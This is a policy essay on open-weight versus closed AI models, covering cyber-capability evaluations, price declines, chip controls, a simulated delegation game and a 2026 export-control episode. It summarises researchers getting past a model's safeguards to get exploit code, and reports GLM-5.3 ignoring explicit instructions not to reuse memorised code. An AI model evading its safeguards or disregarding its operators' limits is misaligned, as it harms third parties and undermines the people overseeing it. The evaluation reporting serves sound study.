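UK AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. This slightly understates the lag for V4-Pro, which did worse in the break-in than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and not at the frontier even when it was new.

The lag also depends on the skill. In programming, it was close to zero this August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. KrASIA reports that GLM-5.3 came second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, an outside ranking based on difficult software projects.

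UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. On the other hand, the lag is measured from a closed model's release. A lab can use a model internally for months before then, so open models are further behind the best existing models than the best released ones.

### Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and the May estimate

In May 2026 Amodei said that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* presents this contrast as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink.

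But Amodei was talking about hacking, where K3 was not close to the frontier. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether K3 could turn 41 known flaws in V8, a part of the Chrome browser, into working attacks. K3 never reached the last stage of such an attack, which is running any code the attacker likes on the target, while the best American models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In the simulated break-in, K3 got through 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

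K3 completed the whole break-in once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times. The simulated company was an easy target because it had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberate way in. But many small organisations have weak defences, and UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 could attack such a network by itself once someone had given it initial access.

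K3 was therefore roughly consistent with Amodei's estimate, but GLM-5.3 is harder to reconcile with it. Anthropic gave selected partners Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, less than five months later. The Anthropic analysis *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) states that malicious actors now have access to models with similar abilities. If that is right, the lag was shorter than the low end of Amodei's range. In July, UK AISI had said that its results could not show whether open models would repeat the jump that closed models made in April, and within weeks an open model had done so, at least roughly.

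Whether anyone could have prevented this depends on how the Chinese labs caught up. The White House has alleged that Moonshot distilled K3 from an Anthropic model. If so, Anthropic's service helped its rival, and stricter checks on customers might slow further copying. Chip controls would do less, because a lab that trains on a stronger model's answers can skip many of the expensive experiments.

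GLM-5.3 seems to be a different case. In *GLM-5.3*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert argues that distillation isn't the main explanation. Z.ai's model card, also called *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the later stage in which a developer trains a finished base model on tasks and feedback. Post-training can include distillation, but the card's account still means that a large gain in hacking skill required no new base model. A regulator who only watched for huge initial training runs would have missed it, and Z.ai writes that the skill developed faster than it expected.

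### What falling prices do

A capability can also spread because it gets cheaper to use. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If a job costs C today, it would cost C / 13^t after t years. Suppose that it takes $100 million worth of AI use to search all of a government's software for flaws. The same search would cost:

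- $7.7 million after one year
- about $590,000 after two years
- about $46,000 after three years

At that rate, the cost halves about every three months. In three years, a small business could afford a job that only a state or a very large company can pay for today.

How fast the cost falls differs a lot between tasks. In one of Epoch AI's examples, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. That is a 750-fold drop, whereas a steady 13-fold drop each year would give about 47-fold over 18 months.

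UK AISI's figures for hacking tasks also vary widely. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. That is a 2.5-fold fall, close to the 2.4-fold fall expected over four months at Epoch AI's rate. But V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5, a 45-fold fall in five months. These are advertised prices, which a company may set below its computing costs.

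This does not mean that a small group could build the capability for $46,000. Epoch AI measures the cost of getting answers from an existing model, and training is a separate, earlier cost. Training can become more expensive even as the price of use falls. Suppose a lab spends $100 million to train a large model that costs 10 cents per answer. A year later, a rival spends $150 million, half as much again, to train a much smaller model for longer. Its answers are as good but cost 0.8 cents each, about a thirteenth of the earlier price, because a smaller model needs less computing power to run.

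Falling prices let more people use a capability once someone has built it and given them access. With open weights, nobody controls access, so price largely determines how far the capability spreads.

Open-weight AI has already spread widely. According to Axios, the five most used models in July on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese and open-weight. Most companies don't need the smartest model for summaries or customer service. A policy that keeps only the most advanced models in few hands would leave much of this everyday use, and many of the agents on any future network, outside anyone's control.

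### Chips as a chokepoint

Training AI is easier to limit than its use, because training takes very large numbers of advanced chips. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, says China lacks the leading chips needed for a competitive frontier model. He says American companies have the most chips and data "so far".

For years, American export controls did not stop Chinese labs from renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. As the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported that month, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, that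 the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this overseas access entirely.

This would make the average lag of open models longer even if each new release were as close to the frontier as before. Let L be the lag on the day of release and R the time between releases. Closed models keep improving in the meantime, so the lag grows from L to L + R just before the next release, and averages:

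L + R/2

Suppose each open model is 5 months behind the frontier when it is released. If a new one comes out every 6 months, the average lag is 8 months. If the gap between releases doubles to 12 months, the average lag rises to 11 months, and people who rely on the open model are up to 17 months behind the frontier. Models released less often could also be further behind when they come out, which would increase the lag further.

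The estimate for Moonshot comes from unnamed sources, and a company that wants the rule relaxed has a reason to exaggerate its effect, though it also has a reason to play it down to reassure investors. The rule has been in force for only two weeks, so nobody can measure its effect yet. To change the average lag of the best open model much, the rule would have to slow Z.ai and DeepSeek as well as Moonshot, because either could release a model while Moonshot is delayed. American developers could fill the gap too. Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, launched an open-weight model in July, and Nvidia is expanding its range of open models.

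Chips also limit what people can do with weights that are already public. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) puts the minimum for running the model at 217 gigabytes. Lambert puts its size at about 750 billion parameters, or 1,500 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the 217-gigabyte version must be heavily compressed and is probably somewhat less capable. A criminal group could still buy or rent a suitable machine, but running thousands of copies at once, as a large company can, would be much harder to afford and to hide.

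The chokepoint would be weaker if developers could train a leading model across many small sites. The main difficulty is moving data between them. Sending the full 1,500 gigabytes over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 33 hours. If the sites had to exchange a complete update after each of 10,000 training steps, sending alone would take 38 years. If each site trained by itself for 500 steps between exchanges, this would fall to about four weeks, and better compression would reduce it further. But the copies would drift apart between exchanges, and merging them could lose some of what each had learned.

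Scattered training is possible in principle, and Project Tapestry's partners plan to combine parameters from separate sites. But those partners are national groups and large companies, which a government could easily find. A household computer can't hold a model of this size. Spreading out a training run doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs. It would therefore help a lab evade a rule aimed at single huge data centres, but not a limit on chip sales, unless the lab could also smuggle chips or buy them under false names.

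Overall, the evidence favours a modest form of centralised control. Governments can probably use chip controls to lengthen a lead of a few months, but each new open release raises the level of AI capability that cannot be withdrawn.

### What testers found in GLM-5.3

Z.ai itself treated GLM-5.3 as risky. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, these safeguards are systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work, together with training to reject malicious tasks.

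The safeguards were weak in Fasano and colleagues' tests, while those on Claude models held. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but this result isn't surprising. UK AISI and CAISI had already found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, and CAISI pointed out in its GLM-5.2 report that people who run an open model themselves can get round its safeguards, however strong they are. The two-week delay was probably more useful for warning defenders than for fixing the model.

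Most of the detailed scores come from Z.ai's model card. On ExploitBench, the test with 41 flaws in V8, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%. UK AISI and CAISI had measured 24% for GLM-5.2 and 32% for Kimi K3 on the same benchmark. Their figure for GLM-5.2 agrees with Z.ai's, which is some reason to trust Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.3. On ExploitGym, a second benchmark for writing attacks, the score with a two-hour limit rose from 29 to 105.

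Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). Fasano and colleagues quote CAISI's assessment of 17 September, which ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber capability.

GLM-5.3 is better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. On CyberGym, which tests finding flaws, Z.ai reports scores of 84.5 for GLM-5.3, 83.8 for the closed model Fable 5 and 83.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, also closed, which is effectively a tie. KIberblick notes that GLM-5.3 remained behind both closed models at writing the finished attack.

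Irregular, a security company, ran a more realistic test. Its 13 scenarios draw on real incidents, and the model has to choose a route, coordinate steps that depend on one another and recover when something fails. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks and completed three scenarios at least once. Irregular had never seen an open model do better. But counting a scenario as completed after one success is a generous standard, and the model failed the other ten on every attempt. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models.

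Irregular first saw similar progress in a closed model with GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. That would put GLM-5.3 about eight months behind on these scenarios, a longer lag than the comparison with Mythos Preview suggests.

Some of the scores for finding flaws may be too high. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular reviewed, code the model had memorised in training contributed to the answer. A model that has memorised the original code can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, but this doesn't help it find a flaw that was already in the original. Closed models also used memorised code, so memorisation may affect comparisons between models less than it affects their absolute scores.

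GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular explicitly told it not to. A company with no interest in hacking might download the model, give its agent a list of forbidden actions and connect it to other companies' agents. If the agent ignored the list, it could harm those companies as well as the one that deployed it.

### Harm in the real world

Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals have most to gain from a private assistant that helps a little with many tasks. No single task holds back most of the criminal economy, which includes people who sell access to hacked networks, move money or sell tools. With an open model on their own machines, a few criminals could manage teams of hacking agents through every stage of an attack, and no company would see their requests. On this view, a model can be dangerous without matching Mythos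 Preview.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads a joint warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand as a sign that the agencies no longer think anyone can limit strong hacking tools to benign users. That view seems right in the long run, but "moot" goes too far. Defenders with early access to Mythos Preview had more than four months before the weights of GLM-5.3 appeared. They made repairs slowly in those months, which is a reason to use such time better.

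The attacks that Saxe fears have not clearly happened. In response to the alarm over GLM-5.3, Lambert said that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by early October. The reports from Irregular and Japan at the end of that month described tests, not attacks. In June, a researcher quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) said that the AI-made exploits seen in real attacks were still poor. Axios' August article on GLM-5.3 reported that attackers had reportedly used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government. That attack is weak evidence about open weights, because it came before GLM-5.3's weights were released and an open-source agent can run on a closed model.

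Lambert's point is fair, but it is weak evidence of safety. The weights had been public for only about five weeks. Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance that GLM-5.3 had been used in a serious attack by then, and that investigators would have publicly identified the model in one such case out of five. The lack of any attribution should lower their estimate to 44%. The one in five is a guess, but attribution is often slow, and an attacker with a private copy leaves no record with the developer.

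This also distorts comparisons between open and closed models. Saxe cites Anthropic's reports of criminals and spies who used Claude for attacks. Those cases are public largely because Anthropic could see what its customers were doing. Nobody can monitor the use of downloaded models in the same way, so known incidents will overrepresent closed models, whichever kind attackers prefer.

Figures on software flaws avoid this problem because they count attacks regardless of which model helped. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports more than 100,000 flaws recorded by mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has remained near 1.4%.

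The number of exploited flaws roughly doubled even though their share of the total held steady, because 1.4% of last year's total is under 700 and 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400. If defenders had found many more flaws while attackers carried on as before, the share would have fallen by about half. The increase doesn't show that open models were responsible, since attackers also use closed models and older tools, and more than half of the year had passed before GLM-5.3 came out. It also doesn't show that the damage doubled, because one flaw in a widely used program can matter more than hundreds of others.

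### What defenders gain

Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders. Z.ai goes further and presents the model as a challenge to restricted access. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argues that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools instead of depending on a few closed labs.

There is some evidence that open models can help defenders. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that Z.ai used the model on real code and found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, of which 1,097 were of medium or high severity. They included flaws in operating systems and browser engines, some about 40 years old. A hospital or bank could run the same search on private code it isn't allowed to send to another company's servers. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the July break-in shows that an open model can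 also help after an attack.

Z.ai supplied these counts, which are of flaws found, not fixed. As with Project Glasswing, people then have to check each report and write a repair. An attacker needs only one flaw that defenders have missed, and can study a published fix to attack systems that haven't installed it. Open models will help defenders most where the models also write and test repairs, and where someone installs those repairs quickly. A large cloud company can do that more easily than the small teams Z.ai has in mind.

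The type of release also affects whether defenders get a model before attackers do. An open release gives it to both on the same day, while a limited release gives chosen defenders a head start but leaves everyone else without access. Z.ai's two-week delay could have combined the advantages of both if Z.ai had given the model to the maintainers of important software during those weeks. A longer delay, with access for many small teams, would be a reasonable compromise for the next model of this kind, although a developer who expects a rival to publish first has little reason to wait.

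### The biology trial

Biology is the field where a single misuse could do the most damage. The best direct evidence is a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. This result is plausible because laboratory work takes manual skill and practice that written advice may not replace.

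The trial found no significant difference, but it could reliably rule out only a large effect. Suppose it had two equal groups, and AI help doubled the share of novices who finished the tasks from 10% to 20%. A trial of that size would still fail to find a significant effect about six times out of ten. The trial also tested novices, and someone with a biology degree might gain more from a model's advice because they already have the manual skills.

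The main limitation of the trial by Hong and colleagues is that it tested models available in mid-2025. CAISI found that the open model GLM-5.2 was similar in general ability to a closed model from December of that year. Open models have therefore probably passed the ones in the trial, though UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its results on hacking. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models CAISI compared it with. A new trial using current open models and people with some laboratory training would be much more informative about the risk of releasing the next open model.

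## Can those at the centre be held to account?

Keeping the strongest models a few months ahead of open ones means letting somebody decide who may use them and on what terms. Critics of concentrated power expect whoever decides to abuse that position sooner or later. Users who object to a decision can leave or appeal to someone who can overrule it. How well either works depends on details such as how long a contract lasts and who hears the appeal.

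Polycentric governance rests on the idea that members can leave only if they have somewhere to go. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren wrote about polycentric systems in a 1961 paper on metropolitan government. The centres in such a system are fairly independent, compete for members and cooperate where it benefits them. A family can move to the next town if its own raises taxes and neglects the schools, and a firm can move its agents to another marketplace if the first favours a competitor.

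A common argument for having several centres is that different jobs suit authorities of different sizes. A town can collect its own rubbish, but a river may need a regional authority. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) adds another argument, that as a group grows, whoever runs it has less reason to treat each member well.

### Why large groups are hard to discipline

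In the model, n agents can each work alone or join a group. One member of each group, the centre, makes decisions for the others, called delegates. For example, several firms might share a directory for their agents. The directory costs about the same to run for three firms as for thirty, but the firm that runs it could make the others' listings hard to find.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the worked case |
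|---|---|---|
| **m** | Number of members in a group, including the centre | varies |
| **κ** | Fixed cost of running a group for one round, which the members split equally | 1 |
| **ℓ** | What a delegate loses per round by giving up control of its own decisions | 0.6 |
| **d** | What the centre gains per round, and the delegate loses, when the centre exploits that delegate | 0.4 |
| **δ** | Probability that the game continues after each round | 0.99 |
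| **L** | Number of rounds before a member gets a chance to leave | 5 |
| **α** | Probability that an exploited delegate finds out and leaves at that chance | 1 |

An agent on its own pays the whole cost κ in every round. A delegate in an honest group pays a share of the cost, κ/m, and also loses ℓ. Joining is worthwhile if κ/m + ℓ is no more than κ, which rearranges to:

m ≥ κ/(κ − ℓ)

With the values in the table, this gives 1/0.4 = 2.5, so a group needs at least three members. In a group of three, a delegate pays 0.93 per round instead of 1. In a group of 30 it would pay 0.63, so delegates should want the largest group they can find, as long as the centre is honest.

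The larger the group, the less the centre loses when one delegate leaves. Its share of the cost rises from κ/m to κ/(m − 1), an increase of κ/(m(m − 1)). That is 0.167 per round in a group of three, 0.024 in a group of seven and 0.001 in a group of thirty.

Suppose the centre exploits one delegate for a whole lock-in period. It gains d in each of the L rounds, but later rounds count for slightly less because the game may have ended by then:

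d + dδ + … + dδ^(L−1) = d(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ)

The delegate then leaves with probability α, and the centre pays the higher share in every round after that. Its expected loss is:

αδ^L × κ/(m(m − 1)) × 1/(1 − δ)

Exploitation doesn't pay if the loss is at least as large as the gain. The factor 1/(1 − δ) appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves:

m(m − 1) ≤ ακδ^L/(d(1 − δ^L))

For the values in the table, the right-hand side is about 48.5, so a group of seven meets the condition (7 × 6 = 42) but a group of eight does not (8 × 7 = 56). In a group of seven, the centre gains 1.96 by exploiting one delegate but loses 2.26. In a group of eight, it gains the same amount but loses only 1.70.

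Groups should therefore have three to seven members. For n agents, the number of centres must be at least n divided by the largest group size, rounded up, and at most n divided by the smallest group size, rounded down. For 30 agents, that means five to ten centres. A single centre would use the fewest resources, but the threat of one member leaving would hardly restrain it.

The largest safe group size falls quickly if members find it harder to notice mistreatment or to leave. Halving α to 0.5 lowers it from seven to five. Raising L from 5 rounds to 20, as a long contract would, lowers it to three. Making both changes lowers it to two, and no group is then both safe and worth joining.

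Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite some evidence of a similar pattern among people. In experiments, members of Chilean fisheries often formed a single group that included everyone when monitoring was cheap. Without monitoring, they formed many more, much smaller groups.

The formula describes only what the threat of exit can achieve. Larger groups can still survive, because members may tolerate a lot of exploitation. In a group of 14, a delegate's share of the cost is 0.07 and it loses 0.6 in control, so it does slightly better than it would alone even if the centre exploits it in four rounds out of five.

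### Thirty agents choose their leaders

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then had AI agents play the game. Each of their ten simulations had 30 agents, all running the small model GPT-6 Luna, and lasted 20 periods of five rounds. In five simulations, one randomly chosen agent began as the centre of a group of all 30. In the other five, every agent began alone, and a randomly chosen volunteer could recruit the rest. Exploited delegates always found out and had to leave at the end of the period. They could then join another centre, offer to lead a group, or work alone.

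| Result | One centre at the start | No centre at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Periods with at least two groups of 3 to 7 members | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Share of agents' rounds spent in groups of that size | 24.6% | 29.2% |
| Share of delegates' rounds in which the centre exploited them, after the first period | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Centres' share of the gains from forming groups | 104.4% | 91.9% |

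Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call a period polycentric if at least two groups have between three and seven members. All ten simulations had such periods, but none stabilised. Groups grew to as many as 14 members, the centre exploited them, members left, and new groups formed.

Having several centres didn't protect delegates much. The gains in the last row are measured against working alone, so a share above 100% means that delegates as a whole would have been better off never joining. This happened in four of the five simulations that began with one centre. In all five simulations where agents began alone, delegates as a whole gained slightly.

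Exit was a weak check mainly because centres could replace the members they lost. The formula assumes that an empty place stays empty, but in the simulations other agents could fill it. A delegate who had left could not return immediately, but before each later choice of group it had a one in two chance of being allowed back.

If a replacement arrives after R rounds, the centre bears the higher share only for those R rounds, so the right-hand side of the condition is multiplied by 1 − δ^R. The largest safe group falls from seven members to three if replacement takes 20 rounds, and to two if it takes five. A group of two is too small for anyone to want to join. A centre that can refill a place within one period loses little even if every exploited member finds out and leaves.

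The centres' behaviour also depended on the model. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues showed GPT-6 Sol, a larger model, the same situations that Luna agents had faced. Both nearly always volunteered to lead, Luna in 96.5% of 4,551 cases and Sol in 99.2%. But in 1,988 decisions about how to treat delegates, Sol began to exploit at least one additional delegate 41.8% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Luna. When Luna did exploit, though, it targeted a larger share of the available delegates.

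In 440 of these cases, Sol chose to exploit and Luna didn't. Luna's written explanations in those cases were mostly about the extra cost after members left, while Sol's were mostly about how soon others would replace them. Sol's reasoning fits the simulation's rules better, because members did return. If more capable agents are generally better at noticing this, the threat of members leaving will restrain them less. But this is a guess based on two models, and a model's explanation may not be the real cause of its decision.

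Each starting condition had only five simulations, and decisions within a simulation affect one another, so chance may explain part of the gap between 52.9% and 42.2%. Sol answered isolated questions from Luna's games, and nobody has seen how a population of Sol agents would develop. The instructions also told every agent to maximise its own payoff, so the exploitation rates don't show how these models would treat a customer by default.

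Agents in the game also couldn't see how a centre had treated others. A real marketplace would have reviews and gossip, so a centre that mistreated agents would find it harder to recruit replacements. But real mistreatment is often hard to detect, while agents in the game always detected it.

The game differs most from an AI company in how much the centre loses when a member leaves. In the game, it loses only that member's contribution to a shared cost, which becomes tiny in a large group. A company that charges $200 a month loses $200 a month when a customer leaves, however many customers it has. Customers' ability to leave may therefore restrain such a company more than the formula implies, provided that they notice the mistreatment and have an alternative.

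### A limit that users could not see

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was limited to a few partners in Project Glasswing. Within a week, users had faced restrictions from both the company and the US government.

Anthropic's own restriction applied to people who used Fable 5 to develop frontier AI, for example by building infrastructure for training large models. Anthropic wrote in its documentation, quoted by Willison (2026), that Claude would give less effective help with such requests and that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". Anthropic's reason was that recent models can speed up their own development. Its terms of service already forbade customers from using Claude to build competing models.

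A researcher who received a poor answer could not tell whether Anthropic had weakened it on purpose. In the delegation model, α is the probability that a user notices, multiplied by the probability that a user who notices then leaves. If one user in ten notices and half of those who notice leave, α is 0.05, and the largest safe group in the worked case has two members.

Within two days of the release, Anthropic promised to make the restriction visible, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". Complaints brought about this change much faster than departures could have, but only because Anthropic had disclosed the policy in its documentation. The restriction stayed in place, although Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, would have preferred Anthropic to drop it.

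### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States who weren't permanent residents, including some of Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

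Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, Americans included. Its older models remained available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a commercial model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

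Lutnick relaxed the controls in two steps, starting with Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. On 26 June he let a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees use it again, along with Anthropic's foreign employees. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. OpenAI agreed without being ordered to.

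A report by researchers at Amazon prompted the letter. They had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. The two sides disagree about how serious this was. David Sacks, by then no longer the White House's AI adviser, defended the government. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that he said the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

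Anthropic called the finding narrow and minor. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws when given the same tasks. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small and much older Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with the Amazon report could check it, and the government has published nothing that contradicts it.

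If Anthropic is right, the order did little to keep these abilities from foreign attackers, who could already download Kimi K2.7. The government may have had other evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", as S&P Global (2026) reports. He has not made that evaluation public.

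The secrecy also left the government's motives open to doubt. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Anthropic was still challenging that in court. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) notes that some people suspected the government was targeting Anthropic. Outsiders can't tell whether the order was a hurried safety measure or a punishment. If the government's reasons were good, a written explanation would have helped it too.

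### Who could have overruled it

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the Bureau of Industry and Security demand a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. His order went much further and covered every foreign national.

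It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export, since the user never receives the weights or the code. Mayer Brown points to three opinions the bureau issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote access to cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests many lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover it.

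The government does have legal arguments. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026) suggests that it might point to distillation, which can copy part of a model's ability. The essay finds this unconvincing, because the rules don't treat ordinary software as released source code just because an expert could reconstruct the code. Rozenshtein considers another theory, that certain answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are themselves controlled technology. He judged the order's legal basis plausible, at least on its face.

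No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

The export rules provide an appeal, but a weak one. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756* (2026), a company has 45 days to appeal to the bureau's under secretary, who may refuse a hearing and must decide "within a reasonable time". The order stays in force during the appeal unless the under secretary suspends it, and the under secretary's decision is final. In this case the under secretary was Kessler, who reports to Lutnick and later defended the order in Congress.

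Courts have less power over such decisions than over most acts of government. *Sec. 4821* (Justia, 2024) exempts export controls from the usual requirements for public notice and judicial review of agencies. A company can still argue, as Legion did, that the department went beyond its legal authority. But the government may show classified evidence to the judge alone, so the company might have to respond to evidence it can't see.

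The controls ended through a negotiation in which the customers who had lost access had no part. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. It also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future releases. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane, which represented Legion, objects that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and guaranteed no notice, hearing or appeal.

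Four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick on 18 June (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities, what would lead him to lift the order and who would decide. They also asked whether he had followed the consultation process that the law sets out for emerging technologies. Kessler told the House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to.

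An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme in which companies show new models to the government before release, and it expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Kessler said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part. A company that might lose its main product in 90 minutes will probably feel it has to.

The government needs to be able to act before it has fully explained its reasons. If Amazon's researchers had unlocked a powerful weapon, months of public consultation would have been too slow. But an urgent order can still have a time limit. For example, it could lapse after ten days unless the department gave its reasons to an independent reviewer and the company was allowed to respond. Under that rule, Lutnick could still have stopped Fable 5 that Friday evening. Anthropic supports a government power to block releases, and it also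 wants the law to set clear and fair procedures.

### Somewhere else to go

Customers who can't appeal may still be able to leave, but they have few large suppliers to choose from. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, that three providers handle about 88% of American companies' use of language models through programming interfaces. If the three had equal shares and one shut down, each of the other two would have to handle about 50% more use to take on its customers.

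The estimate comes from a 2025 report that predates Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The market may have become less concentrated since then, as the popularity of Chinese open models on OpenRouter suggests. The estimate also leaves out companies that run downloaded models on their own machines.

The number of companies also overstates how much choice customers have. A customer who dislikes Anthropic's prices or hidden restrictions can move to OpenAI, but moving doesn't help against an order from the Commerce Department, which has authority over both. When it comes to such orders, all the American providers are one centre, and OpenAI's agreement to limit GPT-5.6 shows that the department can influence the others without issuing an order.

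A downloaded open-weight model would have kept running through the June controls. Hrant Kostanyan, who wrote the World Economic Forum article, compares this to owning instead of renting. He works for Reflection, which signed the July letter in favour of open weights, but the comparison is fair within limits. The government could still forbid American companies to use a particular model, but it would have to act against each of them and could do little about users abroad.

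Open models could also protect customers who never switch. In the delegation game, an agent that works alone bears the full cost of 1 per round. Suppose an open model lowers this to 0.8. A delegate in a group of 14 would then do better alone if the centre exploited it in more than about a third of rounds, compared with about four-fifths before. A centre that wants to keep its members would have to treat them better, provided they can find out how it treats them.

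Switching models takes preparation. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised companies to look for every internal tool, sales platform and autonomous agent that might call one of the suspended models. They also had to check that a replacement met their own rules and their promises to customers. A company that has already tested an open model on its own work might manage this in a day, but one that starts looking after the shutdown could need weeks, longer than the June controls lasted. Spencer Fane suggests that customers require their AI suppliers to show in advance that they can substitute another model.

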